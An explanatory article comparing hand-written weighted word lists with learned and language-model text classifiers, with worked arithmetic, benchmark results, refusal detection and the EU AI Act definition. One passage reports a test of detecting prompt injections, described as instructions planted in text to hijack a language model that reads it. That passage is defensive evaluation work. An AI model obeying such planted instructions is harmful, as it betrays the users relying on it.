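# Hand-Editable Text Classifiers: How Word Lists Are Read, Diagnosed and Patched, Compared with Learned Models

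## What makes a text classifier readable and editable

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint". Examples include spam filters, programs that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and programs that identify the language of a page. Some classifiers use a list of words, phrases or patterns, each with a label or a number attached, which a person can read and change. Others are learned models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine the output) were fitted to example texts by a computer. Some learned models are nearly as easy to read as a handwritten list, but most neural networks are opaque, meaning that a person cannot tell from their parameters why a text received its label.

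Word lists are appealing because someone who spots a mistake can find and change the entry that caused it. The usual worry is accuracy, since customers can word a complaint in more ways than the list's writer will think of.

### The scoring rule

The simplest word list is flat: any text that contains an entry gets the label. A weighted list works by addition instead. Each entry *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, a positive or negative number. To score a text *x*, count how often each entry occurs in it, *cᵢ(x)*, multiply each count by the entry's weight, and add up the results:

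*s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(x)*

The classifier flags the text when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. A small list for catching customer complaints, with a threshold of 3, might look like this:

| Entry | Weight |
|---|---|
| terrible | +3 |
| broken | +2 |
| critical | +2 |
| refund | +1 |
| thanks | −2 |

The message "The charger arrived broken and the box looked terrible" contains "broken" (+2) and "terrible" (+3), so it scores 5 and the classifier flags it. "Thanks, the refund arrived" contains "thanks" (−2) and "refund" (+1), so it scores −1 and passes. Words outside the list add nothing, and word order doesn't affect the score. Unless the program ignores capitals and splits off the comma, "Thanks," will not match "thanks", and the second message will score +1.

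People used rules of this kind long before machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces hand-designed scoring systems back to at least 1928, when the Burgess model awarded points to predict which offenders would violate the terms of their release, and counts hundreds more developed by physicians. In email, the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message and compares the total with a threshold. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* works through a spam email that got past a filter whose owner had set the threshold at 9. Six rules matched, including one for "!!!" in the subject line, which added 0.65, and one for a message written only in HTML, which added 0.32. The six scores total 1.271, which anyone can reproduce by hand from the score file, and the program wrote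 1.3 into the email's header next to the names of the rules.

### Counting the errors

A classifier with two labels can make false alarms, which are texts it flags wrongly, and misses, which are texts it should have flagged but didn't. Suppose 20 of 100 messages are complaints, and a word list for finding complaints flags 15 messages, 12 of them correctly. The list has made 3 false alarms and 8 misses.

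Precision is the share of flagged texts that should have been flagged, here 12 out of 15, or 0.80. Recall is the share of texts that should have been flagged and were, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.69. Accuracy, the share of all texts given the right label, is 89%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 80% on the same messages.

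Precision and recall can differ widely. *Bias Ahead* (2026) tested a classifier that detects sensitive prompts to language models. On one dataset, its precision was 0.981 and its recall 0.514, so almost every prompt it flagged was sensitive, but it missed nearly half of the sensitive prompts. The ordinary average of the two numbers is 0.75, but F1 is 0.67 because it is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number.

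With a weighted list, changing the threshold is the quickest way to trade one kind of error for the other. At a threshold of 3, a message whose only listed word is "broken" scores 2 and goes unflagged. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch it, but would also flag every message whose only listed word is "critical", including those that aren't complaints. The right setting depends on which error does more harm. For most people, losing a real email to the spam folder is much worse than seeing a piece of spam, so jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* recommends a threshold at which false alarms are far rarer than misses. The program's manual, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, describes the default of 5.0 as "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user, and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider.

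These measures mean little if the tester computes them on the texts that shaped the classifier. If someone reads a batch of missed complaints and adds a word for each one, the list will do well on that batch. The remedy is to test on held-out texts, which are labelled texts that nobody uses to write or fit the classifier. *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification* (Suvanto, 2025) divided a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews into 20,000 for fitting the weights, 5,000 for choosing the best version and 25,000 for the final test.

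Held-out labels can be wrong. Each label in that collection comes automatically from the reviewer's score out of ten (4 or less is negative, 7 or more is positive), and Suvanto cites an estimate that about 2.9% of the test labels are incorrect. A classifier that judged every review correctly would therefore appear to make about 725 mistakes.

### Readable and editable

A classifier is readable if a person can work out its decision from the rule itself. It is editable if a person can change one part by hand and know what that change does. Anyone can overwrite a number in a neural network, but predicting the effect is harder.

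In the complaint list, raising "refund" from +1 to +2 adds 1 to a text's score each time the word occurs and doesn't change the score of texts without it. The message "Thanks, the refund arrived" would move from −1 to 0 and still pass. The editor knows which messages' scores can change, by how much, and in which direction, but can't tell from the list how many of next week's messages will cross the threshold, since that depends on what customers write.

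The main kinds of classifier differ on both counts:

| Kind of classifier | Readable? | Editable? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat word list | Yes | Yes: a new entry can only add flags |
| Weighted word list | Yes, by adding up | Yes: a new weight affects only texts that contain the entry |
| Regular expressions | Yes, for those who know the notation | Yes, with care about what else a pattern matches |
| Learned linear model with a table of word weights | Yes, one text at a time | Yes, as with a weighted list |
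| Written prompt run by a language model | The prompt is, the decision is not | Easy to change, but nobody can read off the effect |
| Neural network | No | No |

A regular expression is a formal pattern that matches many spellings or phrasings at once. One example in the SpamAssassin manual, `\d+[a-z]+\d+\S*@`, is meant to match sender addresses that mix numbers with letters. It matches one or more digits, one or more letters, one or more digits again, and then any non-space characters up to the @ sign. It therefore matches `4anna1990@example.com` but not `anna1990@example.com`. A reader can work this out with certainty, though probably not at a glance.

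Learned linear models are more like handwritten lists than their name suggests. Suvanto's classifier computes *s = α + Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is how often a word or short phrase occurs, and assigns the positive label when *s* ≥ 0. With *α* = −*t*, this is the scoring rule for the complaint list, except that a training program sets the weights. The program starts with weights between −1 and 1 and classifies every training text. It lowers a word's weight if texts containing that word come out positive too often, and raises it if they come out negative too often. After many rounds, Suvanto keeps the version that does best on the validation texts. In the film-review classifier, "great" at first had a weight of about 1.49 and "terrible" −2.24. Few people would have chosen such a lopsided pair by hand, which suggests that learned weights can mislead a reader. After Suvanto averaged in weights learned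 from a much larger collection of reviews, the two weights were about 1.06 and −1.56, only slightly more balanced. A person can still overwrite either weight and calculate the effect.

Prompts are easy to edit, but the new wording does not show which texts will now receive a different label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that applies a developer's written policy when it classifies a text, so the developer can revise the policy without retraining the model. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model ten wordings of a bare prompt for judging sentiment and ten wordings of a prompt with specific instructions. When they read the answer from the probabilities of the possible labels, mean accuracy was 69.2% with the bare prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points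 between wordings, and 85.4% with the specific instructions, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. On a news-sorting task, however, the specific instructions did worse by the same measure for all the models in the study. These were small models, and the size of the effect may be different in the largest current ones.

For neural networks, researchers have begun to measure how opaque the individual weights are. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero in small language models to see which predictions changed. A larger language model then wrote short code tests describing where each weight mattered, such as "the current word is a verb of speaking". They checked each description by switching the weight back on only where the test held. The description passed if this restored at least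 75% of the lost performance and switching the weight on everywhere else restored no more than 25%. On fresh text, only 0.4% of the sampled weights in one ordinary network and 1.5% in another passed reliably. In two networks whose training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero, 9.6% and 15% of the sampled nonzero weights did.

That is real progress for the sparse networks. But even when a weight passes, its description only covers *when* the weight matters, and an editor of the complaint list knows more than that about "refund".

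### How much a person can take in

Saying that a person can work out a model's decision doesn't specify how much work it takes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed more exact terms. A model is *simulatable* if a person can consider the whole model at once and can step through every calculation for an input in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

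A list of 50 entries is simulatable because it fits on a page and a person can check a message against every entry in a minute or two. At one second per entry, checking a message against 50,000 entries would take almost fourteen hours.

A person can classify a message by hand without reading the whole list. A twelve-word message contains at most 33 different words and phrases of up to three words, and looking up 33 items in an alphabetical table is quick. Lipton makes a similar point about decision trees, where the whole tree can be enormous while the path for any single case stays short, and suggests that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work of running it. A long list takes little work to run, but it fails on size, which matters to an editor. Someone who has looked up a hundred messages in a list of 50,000 entries still has no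 overall picture of it, and may never notice that an entry on one page cancels the effect of another four hundred pages later.

A long list can still be decomposable if each entry is an ordinary word or phrase with a weight that makes sense. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on these weights, because each one depends on what else is in the model. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor rule lists are inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

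How long a word list can get before it stops being readable is a matter of judgement. The limit lies somewhere between 50 and 50,000 entries, and Lipton gives no number. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. By that standard, a reader can keep the five-entry complaint list in mind but would need even the 50-entry list on paper.

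People who can simulate a model may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. Participants who saw a visible model with few features were better at predicting its output. Yet seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizeable error, apparently because they had too much to look at.

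Rudin nonetheless makes a strong case for readable models in high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment. Rudin argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot be wholly faithful to it, because a wholly faithful explanation could replace the model. Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

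How often that condition holds is an empirical question. Rudin's claim that simple models usually perform about as well as complicated ones is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of past arrests. A customer's message is different because, although each word means something, whether the message is a complaint can depend on how the words combine. A sum of word weights leaves out most of that information.

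## Choosing between a word list and a learned model

How much that loss matters depends on the task, so it is worth testing both kinds of classifier. A fair test runs both on the same held-out texts and scores them against the same labels. It counts false alarms and misses separately, because two classifiers with equal accuracy can make very different mistakes. It also records the cost per text, which matters a great deal when classifying a million messages a day.

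Published comparisons often favour the newer method. Wahde, Della Vedova and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable method for automated classification of spoken transcripts and written text*, point out that researchers tune neural networks carefully but run the older word-based methods without tuning, so part of the reported gap may come from this difference in effort. A large language model may also have been trained on the test texts, since popular test collections have been on the web for years and few companies publish what they train on.

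### Jev, a classifier that needs no labelled examples

The newest comparisons concern Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in mid-September 2026. A user sends Jev a text and one or more questions, such as "Is this message a complaint?", and gets back a probability for each permitted answer, not written text. The answer can be a yes or no, a choice among up to 255 named options, or a position on a scale of two to ten levels.

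*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives Jev's price as 4.2 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and its response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe, recommends Jev for decisions where handwritten logic is too brittle, so it competes directly with word lists. Jev is also opaque. TypeSafe has not disclosed its size, architecture or training data, and a user who disagrees with an answer can do little except reword the question or move the threshold.

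In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) was surprised by how well Jev works, but doubts that it will beat a special-purpose classifier on a narrow, well-defined task. Raschka still starts every text-classification problem with word counts and logistic regression, a standard method for learning one weight per word.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested that kind of doubt. They took 24 recent papers whose authors had built a model to label, score or rank texts, and replaced each model with Jev. They kept each paper's test texts, label definitions and measure of success, and gave Jev no labelled examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a shortfall of up to half a point as a match.

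Of the 46 published methods, 38 had learned from their own paper's labelled texts. Jev matched or beat only 4 of these, but all 8 of the others. It succeeded on 5 of the 6 tasks with two labels and on none of the 5 with more than 300 labels. Šuppa and Kopčan chose the 24 papers by hand, 15 of them because they looked hard, so Jev might do better on a random sample.

Where Jev fell short, the most common diagnosis was that the annotators had followed a convention that the label's name doesn't reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, they used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave that label to 150 of the test posts, and Jev gave it to 85. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls to such conventions, but the count is uncertain because a language model drafted the diagnoses and an author then checked them.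 When they added sentences stating the conventions to Jev's questions, scores rose by 2.5 points. A full automated search for better questions, with a small statistical model fitted to the answers, added 14.4 points.

Someone writing a word list can handle a convention like this by reading some of the labelled posts and adding the names and slogans of the groups concerned, but a learned model can pick it up from the same posts. In 13 experiments on tasks where Jev had done badly, Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 labelled texts for training and a further set for choosing between versions. The automated search closed a median of 72% of the gap between Jev and the published method, and typically cost $1.66 in fees. Fine-tuning a smaller neural network, which means training it further on the labelled texts, closed 59%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, closed 97% and took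 about an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

Testing a word list properly requires a few hundred labelled texts anyway, so a learned model's need for labelled data is a much weaker argument for lists than it used to be.

### Thresholds and both kinds of error

In the weeks after Jev's release, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues ran it on 37 public datasets, also without labelled examples (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026). They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 texts and then made no further changes to it. Jev did well when the decision depended on the gist of a short English text. It correctly identified the sentiment of 96.5% of film reviews, and its F1 on spam text messages was 0.938. Its accuracy was lower, at 79.7%, on questions from bank customers, which fall into 77 partly overlapping categories.

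A test on 116 texts shows why the comparison should include both precision and recall. The task was to spot prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack a language model that reads it. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half the attacks. The threshold was in the wrong place, because Jev's probabilities separated attacks from harmless texts well. A randomly chosen attack had a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless text about 98% of the time.

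Changing the decision threshold can change the outcome of a comparison. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, Deußer and colleagues raised Jev's F1 from 0.499 to 0.748 by choosing thresholds on 1,000 separate labelled examples. Tuning did not help when the task was to find clauses that are void under German law, because 0.5 was already the best threshold, and F1 stayed at 0.204.

The whole evaluation took 346,009 requests and cost $9.15, or about 2.6 cents per thousand texts. Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of 5 cents per thousand. A word list costs almost nothing to run, but at these prices most users will care more about the hours needed to write the list and keep it current.

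### Film reviews: the same test for almost everything

Neither study included a handwritten list. IMDb, the collection of film reviews that Suvanto used, is the closest to a common benchmark because researchers have tried nearly every kind of classifier on it. *Additional Experiments Classifying the Sentiment of 50k IMDb Movie Reviews*, an older set of results from Raschka's code repository, adds results for logistic regression and several fine-tuned neural networks.

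| Classifier | Readable? | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes, one text at a time | 88.9% | *Additional Experiments* |
| Linear classifier, IMDb reviews only | Yes, one text at a time | 89.5% | Suvanto |
| Linear classifier with outside reviews | Yes, one text at a time | 92.5% | Suvanto |
| DistilBERT, a small neural network | No | 91.4% | *Additional Experiments* |
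| ModernBERT Large, a newer neural network | No | 95.1% | *Additional Experiments* |
| Jev, no labelled examples | No | 96.5% | Deußer and colleagues |

Suvanto's and Jev's figures come from the same 25,000 test reviews. The rows from *Additional Experiments* use the same collection but may split it differently, so a one-point difference between those rows and the others means little.

The table is somewhat encouraging for readable models, since Suvanto's better version, which sums word weights, is on a par with the small neural network. Most of its gain came from weights learned on about 25 million additional reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Suvanto also tried adding grammatical tags and giving less weight to sentences that describe the plot, where a word like "murder" need not express an opinion. These changes helped little or not at all.

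Jev still made fewer than half as many mistakes, about 875 against 1,880. Wrong labels alone would account for about 725, so either Jev judges film reviews almost perfectly or its training data included some of them. Deußer and colleagues found signs of such exposure on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Jev did better on the questions that need calculation than on the rest, while two open language models did worse on them, as one would expect from models answering in a single step. Deußer and colleagues consider training exposure the most plausible explanation and advise caution about Jev's results on other long-established English tests, which include IMDb.

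All the readable classifiers in the table learned their weights from thousands of reviews. A person writing a list by hand has to guess the weights and will think of far fewer words, so a handwritten list would probably score lower.

### A readable classifier with 4.5 million entries

Wahde and colleagues built their own test to see how much of the gap careful work on a simple model could close. They collected 13.6 million sentences, some from transcripts of American radio shows and the rest from Wikipedia, and trained classifiers to tell spoken from written language. Their own classifier adds up learned weights for single words and two-word phrases, with a small adjustment for the sentence's length. They compared it with logistic regression and other standard methods, and with DistilBERT, all on the same 1.95 million test sentences. In this table, precision and recall refer to the written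 sentences:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, single words | 0.784 | 0.951 | 0.860 |
| Logistic regression, single words | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| Wahde and colleagues' classifier, single words | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| The same classifier, words and pairs | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| DistilBERT | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.974 |

The support vector machine, which also learns one weight per word, finds nearly as many of the written sentences as the best readable classifier but raises far more false alarms, so comparing the two on recall alone would be misleading.

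Wahde and colleagues stress that their classifier's F1 is less than 0.02 below DistilBERT's, and conclude that the choice depends on whether the user needs to understand the decisions. That is a little generous to their classifier, which made roughly 92,000 mistakes on the test set (95.3% accuracy), compared with 53,000 for DistilBERT (97.3%). A user who has to deal with each mistake by hand would notice the difference. The readable classifier is much faster, however. It processed the test set in a few seconds on a desktop computer, while DistilBERT took about 20 minutes. Training took about 9 minutes for the readable classifier and 60 hours for DistilBERT, though on different hardware.

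The task also suits a word-based method. Wahde and colleagues list "yeah" and "they're" among the strongest signs of speech, and "relegation" and "footballer" among the strongest signs of writing. Wikipedia uses "footballer" constantly and American radio almost never does, but the word is hardly formal, so the classifier has partly learned to tell the two sources apart. Wahde and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of sources may have inflated every score in the table.

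The classifier has 4,467,598 entries, so people can read it only one sentence at a time. Nobody could write a list that long by hand, and the result is weak evidence of what a list of 200 entries can do.

A user can judge when to trust the classifier by how far the score is from the threshold. For 55% of the sentences, it was far enough that the classifier was right at least 99% of the time. An opaque model's confidence can be useful in a similar way. On the bank customers' questions, Jev's accuracy was 79.7% overall, but 96.3% on the half of the answers with the highest confidence.

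### Detecting refusals

Developers of language models often need to know whether a model refused a request. Many have used a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which is fast and catches the obvious cases. The list misclassifies replies that apologise and then give full instructions, and replies that decline by changing the subject.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic judges with more than 7,000 human labels. Keyword matching agreed with people far less well than the language model GPT-4o. A model of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the job, did as well as GPT-4o and cost much less to run. Newer classifiers work without this fine-tuning. Šuppa and Kopčan found that Jev matched 87.0% of the human labels on 2,250 replies from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 80.4% for the prompted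 language model in the original 2024 XSTest paper.

A phrase list can give a rough refusal count for one model whose wording the developer knows. It becomes misleading when the developer compares two models, because one may apologise more than the other without refusing more.

### Radiology reports and news: the older record

Radiology was once well suited to handwritten rules. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labeled more than 200,000 chest X-rays from the radiologists' written reports. Its program searched the reports for phrases on a list curated by radiologists, then applied rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The rules mattered because reports name many conditions only to rule them out, as in "no evidence of pneumonia".

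A year later, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, trained a neural network on the rule program's output and then fine-tuned it on a small set of reports labelled by experts. Its average F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist. The model's success was partly due to the rules, which had supplied most of its training labels. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *CheX-GPT*, instead trained a labeller entirely on labels from a GPT model, and it outperformed the earlier systems on 500 reports labelled by experts.

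Social scientists judged word lists more harshly. They had long measured the tone of news with "dictionaries", lists of positive and negative words that researchers often borrow ready-made. Van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes (2021), in *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis*, tested several dictionaries on Dutch headlines about the economy, and none came close to acceptable validity. Machine learning did substantially better, and trained people or crowd workers did better still. Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, also found that learned models beat dictionaries at judging the tone of economic coverage in the *New York Times*. For the easier job of gathering the articles, they recommended keyword searches rather than the ready-made subject categories of news archives.

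Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, extended the comparison to language models, using almost 48,000 tweets and headlines in 12 languages. The models' ratings of sentiment, emotion and similar qualities correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for English-language dictionaries. The dictionaries' correlations are too low to be a good basis for research. The best language models are now well ahead of those in the study.

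### Where lists hold up and where they fail

The rules did much better on X-ray reports than the dictionaries did on news, most likely because X-ray reports are worded more predictably. Radiologists describe a limited set of conditions in conventional terms, while journalists can make the economy sound bad in many ways. A dictionary might well count both words in "unemployment fell" as negative, although the phrase is good news.

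A word list works best when the category is narrow and the wording is fixed, as with product names, error codes, legal boilerplate and swear words. If a company wants to find every message that mentions a particular recalled charger, a list with the model number and its common misspellings may be enough, and anyone can check why the list flagged a message.

Word lists have trouble when the meaning depends on how words combine. Adding longer phrases helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose the company wants complaints about faulty products but not about damaged packaging. It receives the messages "The charger was fine but the box was broken" and "The box was fine but the charger was broken." Both contain the same words, so (ignoring capitals) any list of single words gives them the same score, whatever its weights. They also contain the same two-word phrases, so the list needs a three-word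 phrase such as "charger was broken" to tell them apart.

In Wahde and colleagues' classifier, two-word phrases added almost 4 million entries to fewer than half a million single words, and adding three-word phrases made the results slightly worse. Most long phrases are probably too rare for a program to learn a reliable weight. A person can add "charger was broken" without having seen it, but there are many other ways to say the same thing, such as "It won't charge" and "Completely dead out of the box", that share no useful word with it.

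Irony is even harder for a word list to handle. "Great, my third charger this month" contains no negative words, and "great" makes it score as more positive. Lowering the weight of "great" would also lower the scores of sincere messages that use it. Readers recognize the complaint because they know how long a charger should last, and a word list doesn't contain that knowledge.

General-purpose classifiers have weaknesses, some of which favour word lists. Jev's accuracy falls steeply in languages with little text online. On a news-topic test with seven labels, Deußer and colleagues measured 91–92% for the best languages and 19.6% for Santali, an Indian language, in its own script. Random guessing would give about 14%. A Santali speaker might well write a more accurate word list in an afternoon, though nobody seems to have tried it on this test. Jev can also give different answers to identical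 requests, whereas a word list always gives the same answer. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, nearly all of them answers that Jev had given with low confidence.

It is hard to predict which approach a new task will need. Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from a task's description whether Jev would need labelled examples, and they suggest trying a prompt first because it is cheap. The labelled texts used to test the prompt can also test a short word list. If the list does nearly as well, its owner gets a classifier that is free to run and easy to correct.

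### Counting frustration in Claude Code

Some uses don't call for high accuracy on each text. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, developers who read the code found a regular expression that searches users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". The program appears to log that the user was negative.

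Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, called it "peak irony" for a leading maker of language models to judge sentiment with a list of rude words. Kim still thought the choice sensible, because a pattern costs nothing to run and a language model would be expensive across all of Claude Code's users. Kim said that the result doesn't change how the assistant responds and only helps the company see whether frustration is rising or falling from one release to the next. This is Kim's reading of the code, and Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

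If Kim is right, the pattern can miss most frustrated users and still do its job. Let *p* be the share of messages that are truly frustrated, *R* the pattern's recall, and *f* the share of calm messages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

*q = R·p + f·(1 − p)*

and if *R* and *f* stay the same between two releases, the change in *q* is (*R* − *f*) times the change in *p*. Suppose the pattern catches only 30% of frustrated messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of calm ones. If true frustration rises from 4% to 6%, the flagged share goes from 1.68% to 2.27%. The pattern badly understates the level, but it gets the direction right.

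This works only while *R* and *f* hold steady. If a new release attracts many users who write in Spanish, an English pattern will catch a smaller share of the frustrated messages, and the chart may show an improvement that never happened. A company can guard against this by having people label a small random sample after each release.

Running a model has become fairly cheap since the leak. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reports that a thousand decisions cost 2.9 to 4.3 cents with Jev and from 2.3 cents to $1.50 with six language models. For a service with 100 million messages a day (an invented figure), Jev would cost roughly $3,000 to $4,000 a day and the most expensive language model $150,000. Even $3,000 a day is a lot to spend if the results are used only to draw one line on a chart.

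A pattern that misses 70% of frustrated people is adequate for tracking a trend but poor for judging individual users, such as deciding who gets a call from customer support. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warned in the same article that a signal collected for one purpose can end up in other parts of a product.

In other tasks, false alarms are acceptable but misses are not. The recruitment service Jack & Jill uses Jev to cut 6,000 candidates per job to 2,000, which a second model then reviews more closely. A weak candidate who gets through does little harm, while a strong one who doesn't is lost. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) relays TypeSafe's figures for this case. Jev kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, against 93.9% for the language model it replaced, a difference that was not statistically significant.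 The gain was in cost, which fell from 76 cents to 9 cents per thousand candidates.

### Whether a word list counts as AI under EU law

The choice can also affect whether the European Union's AI Act applies. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some simpler software, but count certain systems that reason from human-encoded knowledge as AI. A complaint list whose entries, weights and threshold all come from a person very probably falls outside the definition. Jev falls inside it, and a linear classifier with learned weights probably does too, even if its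 arithmetic is identical to the handwritten list's. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that clear definitions make regulation easier to enforce consistently, but the word "solely" leaves at least one common case unclear, where a language model drafted the list and a person then approved it.

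## Writing a word list by hand

Anyone who writes a word list, or approves one drafted by a language model, has to decide what the category covers, which words suggest it, which forms and phrases count, how much weight each gets, and how high a score should trigger a flag.

### Defining the category

A written definition settles borderline cases before anyone argues about which words to list. For the complaint list, it should state whether a polite refund request counts, and whether grumbling about a competitor's charger does. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) rejects the common definition of spam as unsolicited commercial email, because an email from a neighbour selling the very bicycle you wanted would fit it and still be welcome. Graham prefers "unsolicited automated email". That definition includes mass political mailings, so a list of sales terms would not be enough.

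Even experts disagree about labels. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* gives the example of a news story about President Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz musician Dizzy Gillespie, which could go under politics, jazz, both or neither. A simple precaution is to have two people label the same hundred texts, then rewrite the definition wherever they disagree.

Some categories depend on things that the text never mentions. Hayes, Knecht and Cellio (1988), in *A News Story Categorization System*, wrote rules by hand to reproduce the labels that human indexers had given to news stories, and had particular trouble with shipping. The indexers had given that label to stories that shippers would want to read, so a list of words about ships can't reproduce their choices. They included stories about rough weather on the St Lawrence Seaway but not on the Rhine, and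 about a devaluation of the Indian rupee but not of the Turkish lira.

### Finding the words

Most people begin with the words that come to mind. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) tested how well this works with 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college. Participants listed keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the US health insurance law, from 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". They could look at a sample of the posts. The median list had 8 words, and no two lists were the same. Of the 149 different words listed, 66% each appeared on only one person's list. In a second task, about the Boston Marathon bombings, the median list had 7 words, and 59% of the different words each appeared on only one person's list.

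These percentages compare the words in the lists, so two lists with few words in common could still retrieve many of the same posts. To see whether the differences mattered, King and colleagues measured the average sentiment of the posts that each of the 43 bombing lists retrieved. Some lists retrieved very negative posts and others fairly positive ones, full of community spirit, so a researcher's conclusion about the public mood would have depended on who wrote the list.

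The participants knew far more words than they listed, since almost every word looked relevant once someone else had suggested it. King and colleagues point to a well-established finding in psychology that seeing one word from a set helps people recall others, but seeing more than a few makes it harder to recall the rest. Having eight words on a list may therefore make it harder to think of a ninth.

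Professionals with much more at stake also missed most of what they needed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied the defence team in a large corporate lawsuit, which was searching almost 40,000 documents with IBM's STAIRS software. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into word searches, which they revised until the requesting lawyer stated in writing that the results included more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then estimated what the searches had missed by having the lawyers judge samples of the remaining documents. Over 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. True recall was probably even lower, because they sampled only part of the collection.

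The lawyers had little reason to be suspicious. They saw only the documents that the searches had found, and about four in five of those were relevant.

One set of searches for documents about an accident used that word together with several names. People critical of what had happened wrote "accident", but those who might be to blame wrote "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. The searches therefore tended to miss documents by the people with the most to hide, which a lawyer would especially want to see.

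For another request, the paralegals had used 3 key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They also traced a piece of equipment called "trap correction" through the files and found four other names for it: "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after a 40-hour week of searching because they ran out of time.

A word list need not do as badly as those searches. To keep the results to a readable number, the paralegals often required four or five terms to appear together, and each extra term excludes more relevant documents. Blair and Maron give the example of a five-term search in which the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each term and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. If these chances are all independent, the search will find 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the relevant documents. A flat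 list doesn't require terms to appear together, so extra entries can raise recall but not lower it, though they also bring more false alarms.

Since people recognise good words more easily than they recall them, it helps to choose from words that already occur in the texts. Reading a few dozen labelled complaints is the simplest way to find them. King and colleagues also offer a way to get suggestions from a large unsorted collection:

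1. Gather a small set of texts that clearly belong to the category, for instance by searching for one unmistakable word.
2. Train several classifiers to tell this set apart from the unsorted collection.
3. Find the unsorted texts that at least one classifier puts in the small set. These are technically errors, but the texts resemble the known examples, so many of them probably belong to the category.
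4. Rank the words that distinguish those texts from the rest, and let a person choose among them.

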